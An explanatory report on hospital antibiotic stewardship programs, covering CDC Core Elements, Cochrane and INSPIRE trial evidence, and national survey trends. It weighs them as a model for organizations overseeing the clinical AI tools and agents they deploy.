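# Hospital stewardship committees as a model for organizations overseeing the AI they deploy

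## What is a hospital stewardship program, and why propose one for AI?

An antimicrobial stewardship program is a hospital's system for improving how its clinicians use antibiotics, the drugs that kill bacteria or stop their growth. Antimicrobials also include drugs against viruses, fungi and parasites, but most of the work concerns antibiotics. A program consists of a committee, named leaders, a small working team, and rules and measurements. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, dates the concept to 1977. Professional societies published the first guidelines in 2007, and in 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published its Core Elements, seven features that it says a hospital program should have.

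In October 2020, three researchers in California proposed that health systems oversee algorithms in much the same way. Whether that is a good idea depends on what stewardship teams do and what problem they exist to solve.

### Why hospitals oversee antibiotic prescribing

Fridkin, Baggs and colleagues (2014), in *Vital Signs*, a CDC report, found that 55.7% of patients discharged from 323 US hospitals in 2010 had received an antibiotic during their stay. To find out how much of this prescribing could be better, reviewers read the records of 296 patients at 36 hospitals. The review covered two common situations, urinary tract infection in patients without a catheter and treatment with the intravenous drug vancomycin. Reviewers found something to improve in 110 cases, or 37.2%. Among the 111 urinary cases, for instance, 23 patients had bacteria in their urine but no recorded symptoms, and 18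 had received treatment without the urine culture that standard practice calls for.

These figures are old, and the 36 hospitals were a convenience sample. A missing culture also doesn't prove that the patient didn't need the drug, so the 37.2% is closer to a rate of prescribing lapses than a rate of unnecessary antibiotic use. It is consistent with the other studies that Fridkin and colleagues cite, in which roughly 30% to 50% of prescribing might be incorrect, usually in dose or duration.

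Comparisons between wards support the same conclusion. Hospitals count antibiotic use in days of therapy, so a patient who takes two antibiotics for one day adds two days. Across 26 wards with a mix of medical and surgical patients, a ward at the 90th percentile used about three times as much as one at the 10th. For fluoroquinolones, a widely used class of broad-spectrum drugs, the difference was eightfold. Some wards surely had sicker patients, but Fridkin and colleagues think prescribing habits probably account for part of the difference.

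Bad prescribing habits persist partly because prescribers rarely see the harm. *Reinforcement Learning for Antibiotic Stewardship in a Simulated Hospital Ward* (2026), a study that trains software to choose antibiotics for simulated patients, describes the prescriber as weighing a concrete benefit to one patient against "a diffuse and delayed cost" to everyone who needs treatment later. That later harm comes from resistance, since antibiotics kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply and spread. According to an estimate cited in the study, bacterial resistance directly caused 1.27 million deaths in 2019 and was associated with 4.95 million.

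Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, foresaw this in 1945. ContagionLive, a news outlet on infectious disease, retells his story of a Mr X who treats himself carelessly with penicillin and makes his streptococci resistant. He infects his wife, penicillin fails to cure her pneumonia, and she dies. Fleming's moral was to use enough penicillin, whereas hospitals today worry much more about using too much. In both cases, a prescription is not purely a matter between a doctor and a patient, because resistant bacteria can spread to other people.

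Antibiotics can also harm patients more quickly, by disturbing the normal bacteria of the gut. This lets *Clostridium difficile* take hold and cause severe, sometimes fatal diarrhea. In two academic medical centers that Fridkin and colleagues studied, 24.9 of every 1,000 patients discharged after taking antibiotics developed this infection, compared with 6.8 of every 1,000 who had taken none. After adjustment for age, other illnesses and hospital, broad-spectrum antibiotics were associated with 2.9 times the risk. Using a model of hospital transmission rather than a trial, the researchers predicted that cutting broad-spectrum use by 30% would reduce *C. difficile* infections by 26%. Part of the reduction would come from sparing patients who never took the drugs but would have caught the infection from someone who did.

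### One order, from the formulary to the committee

An invented order for vancomycin, handled through ordinary steps, shows how a program works in practice. Doctors use vancomycin against serious infections with Gram-positive bacteria, especially strains of *Staphylococcus aureus* that resist the usual penicillins. The hospital in this example has vancomycin on its formulary, the list of drugs approved for use there, and has marked it as restricted.

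On Monday evening a patient on a surgical ward develops a high fever. The ward doctor suspects a bloodstream infection, takes blood for culture and orders vancomycin. The hospital restricts vancomycin, so the order needs preauthorization, or approval before treatment starts. The doctor phones the stewardship pharmacist or an infectious disease physician and explains the case. The person who answers can approve the order, refuse it or suggest another drug. In this case they approve it, because nobody yet knows which bacterium is responsible and delay in treating a severe infection can kill.

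By Thursday the culture results are in. A pharmacist on the stewardship team opens this patient's chart while working through the day's list of patients on restricted drugs. No Gram-positive bacteria have grown and the patient is better, but the patient is still receiving vancomycin. The pharmacist messages the ward doctor with advice to stop it. In this process, called audit and feedback, the team reviews a decision after it has been made and then advises the person who made it. The doctor can decline, and either way the pharmacist records the recommendation and what the doctor did.

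Cases like this were common in the records that Fridkin and colleagues reviewed. Of 185 patients on vancomycin, 40 stayed on it for more than three days although their cultures had shown no Gram-positive growth. Another 9 stayed on it although their cultures grew only a strain of *S. aureus* that simpler drugs could treat. For 17 more, nobody had taken a culture around the start of treatment, so a reviewer on Thursday would have little evidence to work with.

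Preauthorization is a form of restriction, because it limits what the prescriber may do. Audit and feedback, as the pharmacist practices it here, is a form of enablement, which means giving people help, advice or information and leaving the decision to them. Preauthorization can prevent the first unnecessary dose, but the approver has to decide on Monday, when there is little evidence. The reviewer on Thursday knows far more, but by then the patient has been on the drug for three days.

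Finally, the order reaches the committee as one entry in a quarterly table of vancomycin use, advice given, and advice accepted. If the table shows that surgeons keep declining the same advice, the committee can rewrite the treatment guideline, raise the matter with the head of surgery, or conclude that the advice was wrong.

### The committee and the team

In a hospital stewardship program, the committee sets policy and receives reports, while a team of pharmacists and physicians reviews individual cases, usually every working day. This division of labor matters a good deal for AI, but people often obscure it by calling the whole program "the stewardship committee."

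*Evaluating the effects of antimicrobial stewardship program on antimicrobial consumption and resistance* describes one hospital's committee, which began work in January 2024. An infectious disease physician leads the program, with a clinical pharmacist as co-leader. The committee also includes an infection control specialist, a quality specialist, someone from information technology, microbiologists, nurses, surgeons and the heads of the clinical departments. It meets every three months to review antibiotic use, resistance trends and the program's performance, and to guide the program's next steps.

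A group of that size and seniority can get a department to change its rules, but it can't tell a ward doctor on Thursday to stop a drug begun on Monday. That kind of daily review takes people with hours set aside for it, which hospitals count in full-time equivalents (FTE), the working time of one full-time employee. A pharmacist who spends half the week on stewardship is 0.5 FTE. An organization that copied only the quarterly committee meeting would have no daily review.

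### The seven Core Elements

The CDC's list covers both levels. The table follows *The Core Elements of Hospital Antibiotic Stewardship Programs* (CDC, 2026), which pairs every element except education with a "priority", a more demanding version of that element. The CDC first issued the priorities in 2022 for hospitals that already had the basics.

| Core Element | What the hospital does | Priority |
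|---|---|---|
| Hospital leadership commitment | Provides staff, money and information technology | Puts stewardship into the leaders' contracts, job descriptions or performance reviews |
| Accountability | Appoints a leader or co-leaders who answer for the program and its outcomes | Has a physician and a pharmacist lead together |
| Pharmacy and stewardship expertise | Appoints a pharmacist, ideally as co-leader, to help lead the work | Requires leaders to have training in infectious diseases or stewardship |
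| Action | Carries out interventions such as preauthorization or audit and feedback | Does at least one of those two, and writes its own treatment recommendations for common conditions |
| Tracking | Monitors prescribing, the effect of interventions, *C. difficile* infections and resistance | Submits its antibiotic-use data to the CDC's national network |
| Reporting | Regularly gives prescribers, pharmacists, nurses and leaders the figures on use and resistance | Reports at least yearly by prescriber, unit or service, and checks adherence to its recommendations for one condition |
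| Education | Teaches staff and patients about adverse reactions, resistance and good prescribing | None |

The list has become more specific over time. In 2014 the CDC counted a hospital as taking action if it did at least one recommended thing, such as an "antibiotic time out", a check after 48 hours on whether the patient still needs the drug. The agency now names preauthorization and audit-and-feedback as the two most effective interventions in hospitals. It is more cautious about the Core Elements as a whole, describing them as structures and procedures "associated with" successful programs. Nearly 95% of US hospitals formally had all seven by 2021, but a hospital can have them all and still prescribe much as before.

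Tracking also feeds a number that US hospitals use to compare themselves with one another, the standardized antimicrobial administration ratio (SAAR):

SAAR = observed antibiotic use ÷ use predicted for hospitals like it

A SAAR of 1.2 means that a hospital used 20% more antimicrobials than predicted. The ratio measures only quantity, so a hospital at 1.0 may still be giving the wrong drugs to the wrong patients.

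### The 2020 proposal

Eaneff, Obermeyer and Butte (2020) applied the idea to software in *The Case for Algorithmic Stewardship for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Technologies*, a two-page opinion article in the medical journal *JAMA*. They proposed that health systems create algorithmic stewardship programs with a task similar to that of antibiotic stewardship committees. These programs would oversee AI and machine learning tools to make sure their use is safe, effective, fair and beneficial to diverse patient populations. The article defines algorithms broadly, including both complex AI and simple rule-based tools, which would cover an alert that fires whenever a laboratory value crosses a set threshold.

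Fairness is an addition to the hospital model, since none of the seven Core Elements includes checking whether a hospital's antibiotic prescribing serves different groups of patients equally well.

Antibiotic stewardship leaves much undecided as a model for AI oversight. A specialist could have to approve a tool before anyone may switch it on, or might only send advice that clinicians are free to ignore. Hospitals run antibiotic programs both ways. It is also unclear who would do the work. Pharmacists already knew antibiotics when stewardship arrived, but in 2020 no established profession was ready to review the output of hospital algorithms. The evidence for the model comes from antibiotics, and it supports stewardship for AI only if whatever made the antibiotic programs work is also present with AI. The article drew letters, including *Algorithmic Stewardship in Health Care* (Li and Wang,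 2021), and later writers have filled in the design in different ways.

*Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from the surgical society SAGES, models AI oversight on the hospital pharmacy. It recommends an institutional "AI formulary" under a chief health AI officer, who would vet new models, monitor their performance and phase out the poor ones. Monitoring at the bedside would resemble clinical pharmacists' checks that doctors are using drugs properly. Montomoli, Bitondo and colleagues (2024), in *Algor-ethics*, treat algorithmic stewardship more broadly, as oversight of an AI system throughout its life. They are concerned that a tool can fail when it is used in a new setting. For example, a program that learned to diagnose acute kidney injury mostly from patients with poor blood flow to the kidney may do badly on patients whose kidneys are themselves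 diseased.

That concern exposes a gap in the analogy, because an algorithmic steward often has to ask whether the tool works at all. Regulators have already established what an antibiotic such as vancomycin does, so the pharmacist asks only whether a particular patient should have it. Research Triangle Regional Partnership's *Duke AI Health* describes how University of Michigan researchers examined a tool that warns staff of possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In real use, the tool raised false alarms and missed actual cases. A stewardship team that only checked whether nurses responded promptly to the alerts would have made matters worse.

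### Answering for AI that someone else built

Most organizations get their AI from outside. The company that develops and supplies a model or agent is the provider, and the organization that uses it in its own work is the deployer. A hospital using a licensed sepsis alert and a bank using a licensed chatbot are both deployers.

In health care, much of the responsibility for AI now rests with the deployer. Liao, Adelaine and colleagues (2022) describe the AI committee at the University of Wisconsin's health system in *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment*, and write that accountability for safe and effective deployment "ultimately falls onto the health system". The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *AI Governance* describes a "flipped responsibility" in which the health system, rather than the vendor or regulator, has to validate the AI. Most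 US health systems now have some form of AI governance, according to the American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026).

A deployer can test a licensed system on its own data and work, before or during use, without the provider's help. This local validation is the first principle of Wisconsin's committee, for both purchased and home-grown models. The committee can only test systems it knows about, though, and Liao and colleagues acknowledge that some AI probably reaches their clinics unnoticed, inside larger products not marketed as algorithms.

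AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps by using software tools and taking actions, make the deployer's position harder. A sepsis alert produces a score, and a nurse decides what to do about it. An agent in the same hospital's billing office might read an insurer's refusal, search the patient's record, write an appeal and send it, with no person involved until the insurer replies. Afterwards, a reviewer has the trace, the stored record of what the agent was asked, which steps it took and what resulted. If the deployer can get the trace and it is complete, it serves the same purpose for the agent's work as the chart did for the vancomycin order.

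A deployer is responsible for AI that it did not build and cannot fully inspect. Antibiotic stewardship is an attractive model because hospitals were already in a similar position. They don't make vancomycin and can't alter it, so they set out to control who gets it, for what and for how long. But a provider can change a licensed AI model after the deployer has tested it, whereas vancomycin stays the same.

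## Did stewardship change prescribing where it was tested?

Stewardship changed prescribing in most of the places where researchers tested it. The main evidence is a 2017 Cochrane review, *Improving how physicians working in hospital settings prescribe antibiotics*, led by Peter Davey of the University of Dundee. Cochrane gathers the research on a medical question and grades how reliable it is. The review covered 221 studies, more than four-fifths of them from North America and Europe, and the reviewers' search ended in January 2015.

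Of the 221 studies, 58 were randomized trials, which assign the intervention by chance. The other 163 used designs such as tracking a hospital's prescribing before and after it changed a rule. These designs make it harder to exclude other explanations for the results.

### Compliance, treatment time and deaths

The main comparison was between an attempt to improve prescribing and no attempt. The table gives the results from the randomized trials. The two figures for hospital stay come from *Review finds antibiotic stewardship works but not optimally*, a report by CIDRAP, an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota.

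| Outcome | No intervention | Intervention | Evidence | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients treated according to antibiotic policy | 43% | 58% | 29 trials, 23,394 patients | High |
| Length of antibiotic treatment | 11.0 days | 1.95 days shorter | 14 trials, 3,318 patients | High |
| Length of hospital stay | 12.9 days | 11.8 days (1.12 days shorter) | 15 trials, 3,834 patients | Moderate |
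| Deaths | 11% | 11% | 28 trials, 15,827 patients | Moderate |

High certainty means the reviewers think the true effect is close to the estimate. Moderate certainty means they think it is probably close but could be quite different. For prescribing, the Cochrane reviewers think more trials comparing stewardship with no intervention are unlikely to change their conclusions.

The result for deaths matters because doctors who give a broad-spectrum drug "just in case" usually fear undertreating someone. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in deaths runs from one fewer per 100 patients to no difference, so a sizeable rise is unlikely, at least for the kinds of patients in these trials.

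Of the trials, 62% were at high risk of bias, meaning that the way researchers ran or reported them could have skewed the results. For example, the people judging whether a prescription followed policy might have known which doctors had received the intervention. If such flaws had produced the improvement, it should shrink or vanish when the flawed trials are excluded. The reviewers repeated the analysis using only the trials at low risk of bias, and the main results were similar. The high-risk trials therefore aren't responsible for the finding, though this check can't detect a problem that all the trials share, such as a tendency for journals to publish successes.

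The 15-point gain in compliance is also an average over very different interventions. The direction of the effect consistently favored the intervention, but its size varied a lot from trial to trial, so the narrow confidence interval of 14 to 16 points is not a forecast of the gain at the next hospital that tries stewardship. Compliance only means that a prescription matched the policy, so the value of higher compliance depends on how good the policy is.

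Even with the interventions, only 58% of patients got treatment that followed policy, a rate Davey and his colleagues consider too low, CIDRAP reports.

Success on one ward with enthusiastic staff may also be weak evidence that a program would work across a whole hospital. Only 31% of the interventions in the randomized trials covered a whole hospital, compared with 70% in the non-randomized studies, where prescribing improved too. The non-randomized studies have weaker designs, but they are useful here because they are closer to what a hospital would do in practice.

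### Rules, help and feedback

Cochrane sorted the interventions into restriction, such as preauthorization, and enablement, such as advice or reminders.

The reviewers compared them using meta-regression, a method that looks for features shared by the studies with the larger effects, on 29 randomized trials and 91 interrupted time series. In an interrupted time series, researchers track prescribing at regular intervals, often monthly, and check whether its level or trend shifts when the intervention starts. This lets them see whether prescribing was already falling, a decline that could be mistaken for an effect in a single before-and-after comparison.

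Restriction and enablement were each independently associated with larger effects. Restriction also worked better when hospitals combined it with enablement, as they had in 13 of the 29 time series with a restrictive intervention. In the vancomycin example, the pharmacist would not only refuse the order but also explain why and suggest another drug. Cochrane rated the certainty of these findings as high. Seven studies raised concerns that restriction delayed treatment and damaged trust, but Cochrane had much less confidence in the evidence on harms.

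Enabling interventions probably worked better when they included feedback to doctors on their prescribing (moderate certainty). Yet only 4 of the 23 enabling interventions in randomized trials included feedback, as did 20 of the 43 in time series. According to CIDRAP, only about 10% of interventions combined audit and feedback with setting goals for physicians. The average effects in the table therefore come mostly from programs that left out feedback, which seems to be the most useful part.

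The comparison of techniques is weaker evidence because the techniques were not randomly assigned to hospitals. A hospital with enough staff to give every doctor feedback may also have had better laboratories or more interested managers, and meta-regression can't fully separate the effects of those advantages from the effect of the feedback.

*Understanding antibiotic prescribing in the inpatient setting* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a newer synthesis, also found that prescribing improved, though it is based on less evidence. It covers literature up to July 2025 and includes 26 quantitative studies of interventions. In the 14 that measured it, the share of prescriptions that met guidelines rose by a factor of 1.21 (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.42). In a hospital where half of prescriptions met guidelines before, that would mean a rise to about 60%. The rise in the Cochrane review,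 from 43% to 58%, is a factor of about 1.35.

Ma and colleagues also ranked techniques by an "effectiveness rate", and feedback on behavior came out highest at 3.5. The calculation is simple:

effectiveness rate = studies using the technique that fully or partly succeeded ÷ studies using it that failed

Nine studies used feedback, so a rate of 3.5 corresponds to seven successes and two failures. The rate only counts successes and failures, so a study with a tiny but statistically significant effect counts as much as one with a huge effect. If one of the seven successes had been a failure, the rate would have been 2. Two techniques never failed and were left out of the ranking, because calculating their rates would mean dividing by zero. Using more techniques at once wasn't associated with more success.

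Only one of the 26 studies was a randomized trial, and it had a high risk of bias. Results varied enormously between studies. In high-income countries the improvement was a factor of 1.12, but the interval (0.97 to 1.30) includes no effect, and studies after 2010 showed no significant improvement. The synthesis therefore adds a little support for feedback, but it provides very little evidence about how large an effect a well-equipped hospital should expect today.

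Not all the evidence supports feedback. Turner, Coupe and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis to identify behavioural content and active ingredients*, reviewed stewardship education and training and found no individual technique associated with lower antibiotic use. Face-to-face teaching did better than other formats. They also recommend restriction, but that result is hard to use because its coefficient has the opposite sign from that of face-to-face teaching, which would ordinarily mean that restriction went with higher antibiotic use. They call the whole analysis exploratory because they tested a very large number of features on 26 studies.

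### Prompts at the moment of ordering

Ma and colleagues suspect that mature programs in rich countries can improve little further without better-targeted tools, such as real-time decision support. Two large randomized trials in the United States, both called INSPIRE, tested this kind of tool in hospitals that already practiced stewardship.

Gohil, Septimus and colleagues (2024), in *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Pneumonia*, studied 59 community hospitals belonging to HCA Healthcare, the largest private community hospital system in the United States. They paired similar hospitals and randomized within the pairs, assigning 30 to routine stewardship and 29 to routine stewardship plus the prompts. Routine stewardship already included treatment guidelines, a requirement that doctors record a reason for every antibiotic, and staff who reviewed antibiotic use and advised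 on narrower drugs once test results came back.

The trial aimed at the days before those results, when doctors often choose an extended-spectrum antibiotic, one that also covers *Pseudomonas* or bacteria resistant to several drugs. The prompt worked as follows:

1. A doctor orders an extended-spectrum drug for pneumonia, outside intensive care and within 72 hours of admission.
2. The ordering software estimates the patient's risk of having the bacteria that this particular drug is meant to cover. It uses a model that the researchers built from the records of 199,903 pneumonia patients, with details such as earlier infections and recent antibiotics.
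3. If the risk is below 10%, a message recommends a standard-spectrum drug and offers to make the switch in one click.
4. The doctor accepts, or overrides the message and orders the original drug.

This is enablement in the terms used above, because the doctor still makes the decision. The 29 hospitals also received extra education, monthly coaching calls, and reports that their stewardship teams could use to give feedback to departments and individual clinicians.

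The researchers counted days of extended-spectrum therapy during the first three days in hospital for 96,451 patients. Per 1,000 patient-days, use fell from 613.9 to 428.5 in the prompt group and from 633.0 to 615.2 in the routine group. The prompt group ended at 0.70 of its starting level and the routine group at 0.97. Dividing 0.70 by 0.97 removes the change that was happening anyway and gives 0.72. The reduction estimated with the statistical model was 28.4%, with a confidence interval from 22.2% to 34.1%.

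The same hospitals ran a parallel trial for urinary infections, with 127,403 patients. In *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Urinary Tract Infection*, Gohil, Septimus and colleagues (2024) found that the reduction there was 17.4%. In neither trial did the groups differ significantly in length of stay or time to transfer to intensive care. That is reassuring about safety, but the prompts also didn't shorten hospital stays, unlike the interventions in the Cochrane review.

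In the pneumonia trial, doctors switched to a standard drug for only 591 (12.5%) of the 4,718 patients whose orders set off a prompt. The larger change was in doctors' first choice of drug, which was extended-spectrum for 26.1% of patients in the prompt hospitals and 35.5% in the routine hospitals. Doctors may have learned from earlier prompts that few of their patients carried resistant bacteria, a fairly simple lesson because the model classed more than 96% of pneumonia patients as low risk.

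They may equally have learned it from the education or the feedback reports. Gohil and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the prompt's effect from that of the rest of the package. They think the prompt played a prominent part because use fell within three months, and education and feedback usually take longer. That is reasonable, but only a trial of prompts alone could settle the question.

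The result has held up in other infections. *INSPIRE Trial* (Gohil, Septimus and colleagues, 2025) tested the same approach for abdominal infections in 92 hospitals, and the same group ran a parallel trial for skin and soft tissue infections. Early use of extended-spectrum antibiotics fell by 35% and 28% respectively, according to CIDRAP's *Benefits from computerized antibiotic stewardship prompt continue through hospital stay, study finds*. Routine stewardship in American hospitals had therefore left room for further reductions. One caution is that the first 59 hospitals were volunteers, and 79 of the 143 hospitals HCA invited declined.

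### Did resistant infections fall too?

Hospitals want better prescribing partly for its own sake, but mainly because it should mean fewer hard-to-treat infections. Studies of those infections report some very large effects. Baur, Gladstone and colleagues (2017), in *Effect of antibiotic stewardship on the incidence of infection and colonisation*, pooled 32 studies covering about 9 million patient-days. For each study, they divided the rate of infection and colonization with resistant bacteria after the program began by the rate before it. Colonization means carrying a bacterium without being ill from it.

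In the Cochrane review, the effects on similar outcomes were smaller, except for *C. difficile*. Its figures are medians, so half the studies had better results and half had worse ones.

| Outcome | Change in Baur and colleagues | Median change in Cochrane |
|---|---|---|
| *C. difficile* infection | −32% | −48.6% (7 studies) |
| Resistant Gram-negative bacteria | −51% for multidrug-resistant strains | −12.9% (11 studies) |
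| Resistant Gram-positive bacteria | −37% for methicillin-resistant *S. aureus* | −19.3% (9 studies) |

Cochrane rated the certainty of all its figures here as very low. The results varied. In about a quarter of the studies of Gram-negative bacteria, resistance rose by 25% or more after the intervention. The evidence came from 20 non-randomized studies, according to a summary by Davey, Marwick and colleagues for the Scottish government's Chief Scientist Office.

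The two reviews conflict less than they seem to. Baur and colleagues estimated how far resistant bacteria declined in hospitals that started stewardship, while Cochrane's grade is about whether stewardship caused the decline. The studies in the Baur review are also weak evidence of cause. Of the 32 studies, 17 were before-and-after comparisons, and Baur and colleagues rated only two as high quality. Hospitals often start a program because resistance has become alarming, and an alarming rate tends to fall somewhat regardless of what the hospital does.

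Hospitals also tend to make several changes at once. In 10 of the 32 studies, the hospital introduced stewardship together with infection control. In one, a Thai intensive care unit began auditing prescriptions and giving feedback while also isolating patients, cleaning the ward, promoting hand hygiene and bathing patients in antiseptic. Highly resistant *Acinetobacter*, a bacterium that causes problems in intensive care units, became less common, but it is unclear from that study how much the audits contributed. Across the review, stewardship worked better when hospitals combined it with infection control, especially hand hygiene.

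Missing data may further inflate the result. Baur and colleagues excluded 202 articles after reading them in full because they had no data on resistance rates. If researchers are more likely to publish such data when the results are favorable, the pooled figures will be too high.

The fall in *C. difficile* is the most believable of these results. Both reviews found a substantial drop, and prescribing affects this infection directly, since antibiotics make a patient vulnerable to it within weeks. The effect on resistance is less direct. Patients arrive already carrying resistant bacteria from other hospitals, nursing homes and the community, and one hospital's prescribing can't do much about that. Baur and colleagues found no effect on some kinds, including vancomycin-resistant enterococci. The headline *Carefully managed antibiotic use could halve antibiotic resistant infections*, from Britain's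 National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), therefore overstates what hospitals can expect.

### What the studies tested

Almost all of this evidence concerns specific interventions in prescribing, such as a rule, a phone call, a feedback report or a prompt. The clearest example is INSPIRE, where both groups of hospitals already had stewardship programs, so the trials measured what a package of prompts, education and feedback added. They didn't measure the effect of the existing programs, let alone that of the committees in charge of them.

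The reviews also don't isolate the effect of having a committee. *Current evidence on hospital antimicrobial stewardship objectives* (2016) covered 14 objectives, with a literature search for each. According to Baur and colleagues' summary, six were associated with better patient outcomes or lower costs, including following guidelines for the first choice of drug, switching from intravenous drugs to tablets, and consulting a specialist at the bedside. A committee can promote all of these, but a determined pharmacist could start some of them without one. Of the 59 studies that Ma and colleagues included, only nine mentioned an established stewardship program or dedicated funding, though the hospitals in the others may have had programs that the studies didn't report.

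*Association Between Antimicrobial Stewardship Programs and Antibiotic Use Globally* (2023) pooled studies that tried to evaluate whole programs, but it cautions against reading the combined effect as causal because few of the studies were randomized. Many also lacked a comparison group that would have shown whether antibiotic use was changing anyway. A committee may well get the pharmacist hired and the prompt approved, and in that case it deserves some of the credit for what followed, but these studies don't show how much.

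## Why did national antibiotic use stay level once nearly every hospital had a program?

The CDC surveyed 151 US hospitals in 2015 and again in 2023. It found 49.2% of patients on antibiotics in the first survey and 49.1% in the second, although stewardship programs had become nearly universal in between. Stewardship improved prescribing in trials, but national use stayed level, probably because most hospitals already had some kind of program in 2015, many programs still left out the most effective work, and the surveys' one-day counts miss much of what a good program changes.

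### How programs became nearly universal

The CDC issued the Core Elements in 2014 only as guidance. The Joint Commission's accreditation standard followed in 2017, according to *Infection prevention and antibiotic stewardship program needs and practices in 2021* (Coffey, Keller and colleagues, 2023). In September 2019 the federal Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) made stewardship a condition of taking part in Medicare and Medicaid, the two largest public insurance programs. Hospitals had until March 30, 2020 to comply, according to the American Hospital Association. Few hospitals can afford to lose their Medicare patients, so in practice the condition is close to mandatory.

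The federal rules leave most of a stewardship program's design to the hospital. Maliha, Thomas and colleagues (2024) call them "sparse on detail" in *How Might Antibiotic Stewardship Programs Influence Clinicians' Autonomy and Organizations' Liability?* A hospital has to show that it follows nationally recognized guidance, but CMS deliberately didn't specify which guidance.

According to Neuhauser and McDonald (2026) in *CDC Antibiotic Stewardship Updates*, the share of hospitals reporting all seven Core Elements in the CDC's annual survey rose from 40.9% in 2014 to 97.5% in 2024, when 5,212 hospitals took part. Among critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural, it rose from 19.6% to 94.1%. Most of the increase came before the federal deadline, since the overall share was already 76.4% in 2017 and 88.9% in 2019. Guidance and accreditation may have caused most of the increase,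 though some hospitals probably anticipated the federal rule.

The increase looks less impressive when each element is considered separately. In 2014, 93.8% of hospitals already reported taking some action to improve prescribing. The elements they reported least often were leadership commitment (59.9%) and education (61.9%). According to CIDRAP, the share of programs with a formal statement of support from hospital leaders rose from 53% in 2014 to 97% in 2020. So some hospitals may have completed the list by adding a signed statement and some teaching, without changing how they reviewed prescriptions.

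### Where programs fell short

The CDC's six priorities are harder to meet. Only 16% of hospitals met all six in 2024, and 20% in 2025, according to CDC's *Antibiotic Use and Stewardship in the United States* (2026). The table compares the original elements with the stricter versions, using figures from Neuhauser and McDonald.

| Element | Met the basic version, 2014 | Met the priority, 2021 | Met the priority, 2024 |
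|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership commitment | 60% | 63% | 70% |
| Accountability | 72% | 64% | 67% |
| Expertise | 87% | 74% | 80% |
| Action | 94% | 68% | 78% |
| Tracking | 79% | 43% | 82% |
| Reporting | 83% | 33% | 34% |
| Education | 62% | no priority | no priority |

By 2024, about 99% or more of hospitals met the basic version of each element, so the last column shows where they differed. Reporting is far behind the other priorities and hardly changed in three years. It is the priority closest to the feedback that worked well in the Cochrane review. Two-thirds of American hospitals don't meet it, although it requires reports only once a year.

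The share of hospitals submitting their antibiotic-use data to the CDC, by contrast, jumped from 60% in 2023 to 82% in 2024. As Maliha and colleagues note, CMS required hospitals to share these data from 2024. Participation was already growing, and 2,947 hospitals had submitted at least a month of data by August 2023 (CDC, 2023). Still, a 22-point jump in the year the requirement began is hard to attribute to voluntary participation. Hospitals responded to a specific demand that the government could easily check. A law that only required companies to have an AI oversight committee would probably lead them to form committees, but not necessarily to review what the AI does.

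Hospital staff fill in the CDC's survey themselves, so some answers may be generous. Generous answers can't explain the gap between 97.5% and 16%, because both figures come from the same survey. If anything, they would mean that fewer than 16% of hospitals met all six priorities. The larger problem is that hospitals can answer yes while doing very different amounts of work. For example, one might audit a single drug twice a week, while another audits every restricted drug daily.

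*The Association of Antibiotic Stewardship With Fluoroquinolone Prescribing in Michigan Hospitals* covers 48 hospitals, of which 46 had a stewardship program, 43 practiced audit and feedback, and 37 practiced preauthorization. Yet only 14 applied either method to fluoroquinolones, whose use varies widely between similar wards.

### The 2015 and 2023 surveys

Keino, Eure and colleagues published the comparison of the two surveys, *Antimicrobial Use in U.S. Hospitals*, in *Open Forum Infectious Diseases* on July 31, 2026. Both are point-prevalence surveys, which count how many patients have a given condition or treatment at one point in time. In 2023 the researchers randomly sampled 13,653 patients at 218 hospitals in 10 states and checked whether each had received an antibiotic on the survey date or the day before. The figures below come from CIDRAP's *1 in 2 US hospital patients received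 an antibiotic in 2023*.

| Measure | 2015 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Surveyed hospitals with a stewardship program | 79.4% (158 of 199) | 98.6% (215 of 218) |
| Patients on antibiotics, in the 151 hospitals surveyed twice | 49.2% | 49.1% |
| Antibiotic use in neonatal critical care | 23.4% | 17.1% |
| Antibiotic use in mother-baby units | 24.4% | 32.8% |
| Fluoroquinolone use | 9.2% | 2.8% |
| Use of third- or fourth-generation cephalosporins | 12.3% | 18.6% |

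Cephalosporins are relatives of penicillin, and the later generations cover a broad range of bacteria.

So antibiotic use did change in some areas, even though the total stayed level. Use in neonatal critical care has been falling for about a decade, which Keino and colleagues connect with measures such as sepsis risk calculators. These estimate how likely a newborn is to have a serious infection, so that doctors can hold off treating babies at low risk. Other studies found that such measures reduced antibiotic use without increasing bad outcomes. Like the INSPIRE prompts, the calculators address one well-defined decision that doctors make repeatedly.

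In an earlier CDC study of how the Core Elements spread between 2014 and 2021, researchers wrote that there was not yet convincing national evidence that adopting the elements had improved antibiotic use, CIDRAP reports.

### How large a drop should anyone have expected?

About 79% of the surveyed hospitals already had a program in 2015, so only about 19 in every 100 added one between then and 2023. If a new program cut the share of a hospital's patients on antibiotics by a tenth, from about 49% to about 44%, the share across all hospitals would fall by 0.19 × 4.9, or roughly 0.9 percentage points.

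The surveys could easily have missed a drop of that size. Each covered more than 12,000 patients, and chance alone can produce a difference of about 1.2 points in either direction between samples this large. The margin is wider for the 151 hospitals surveyed twice, because they had fewer patients and patients in the same hospital tend to get similar treatment. The surveys could therefore have shown level use even if the new programs worked moderately well.

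Level use is harder to reconcile with the idea that the older programs improved a great deal. They had eight years to improve, and they were in most of the hospitals. If they had also cut the share of patients on antibiotics by a tenth, the total would have fallen by almost five percentage points, and the surveys would have shown that drop unless something else was pushing use up.

### Were the patients sicker?

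Keino and colleagues suggest that the growing complexity of hospital care could have pushed antibiotic use up. If hospitals increasingly treat milder cases elsewhere, the patients who remain will need antibiotics more often, and holding total use level could even be an achievement.

The 2023 survey supports half of this argument, that patients with more complex needs get more antibiotics. Patients were more likely to be on antibiotics if they were in critical care, had a central line, a urinary catheter or a ventilator, were obese, or had been in hospital for 4 to 17 days. Each of these associations held after the researchers accounted for the other factors. But the survey doesn't show that hospitals had more such patients in 2023 than in 2015. Settling the matter would require comparing antibiotic use in the two years after adjusting for how ill the patients were.

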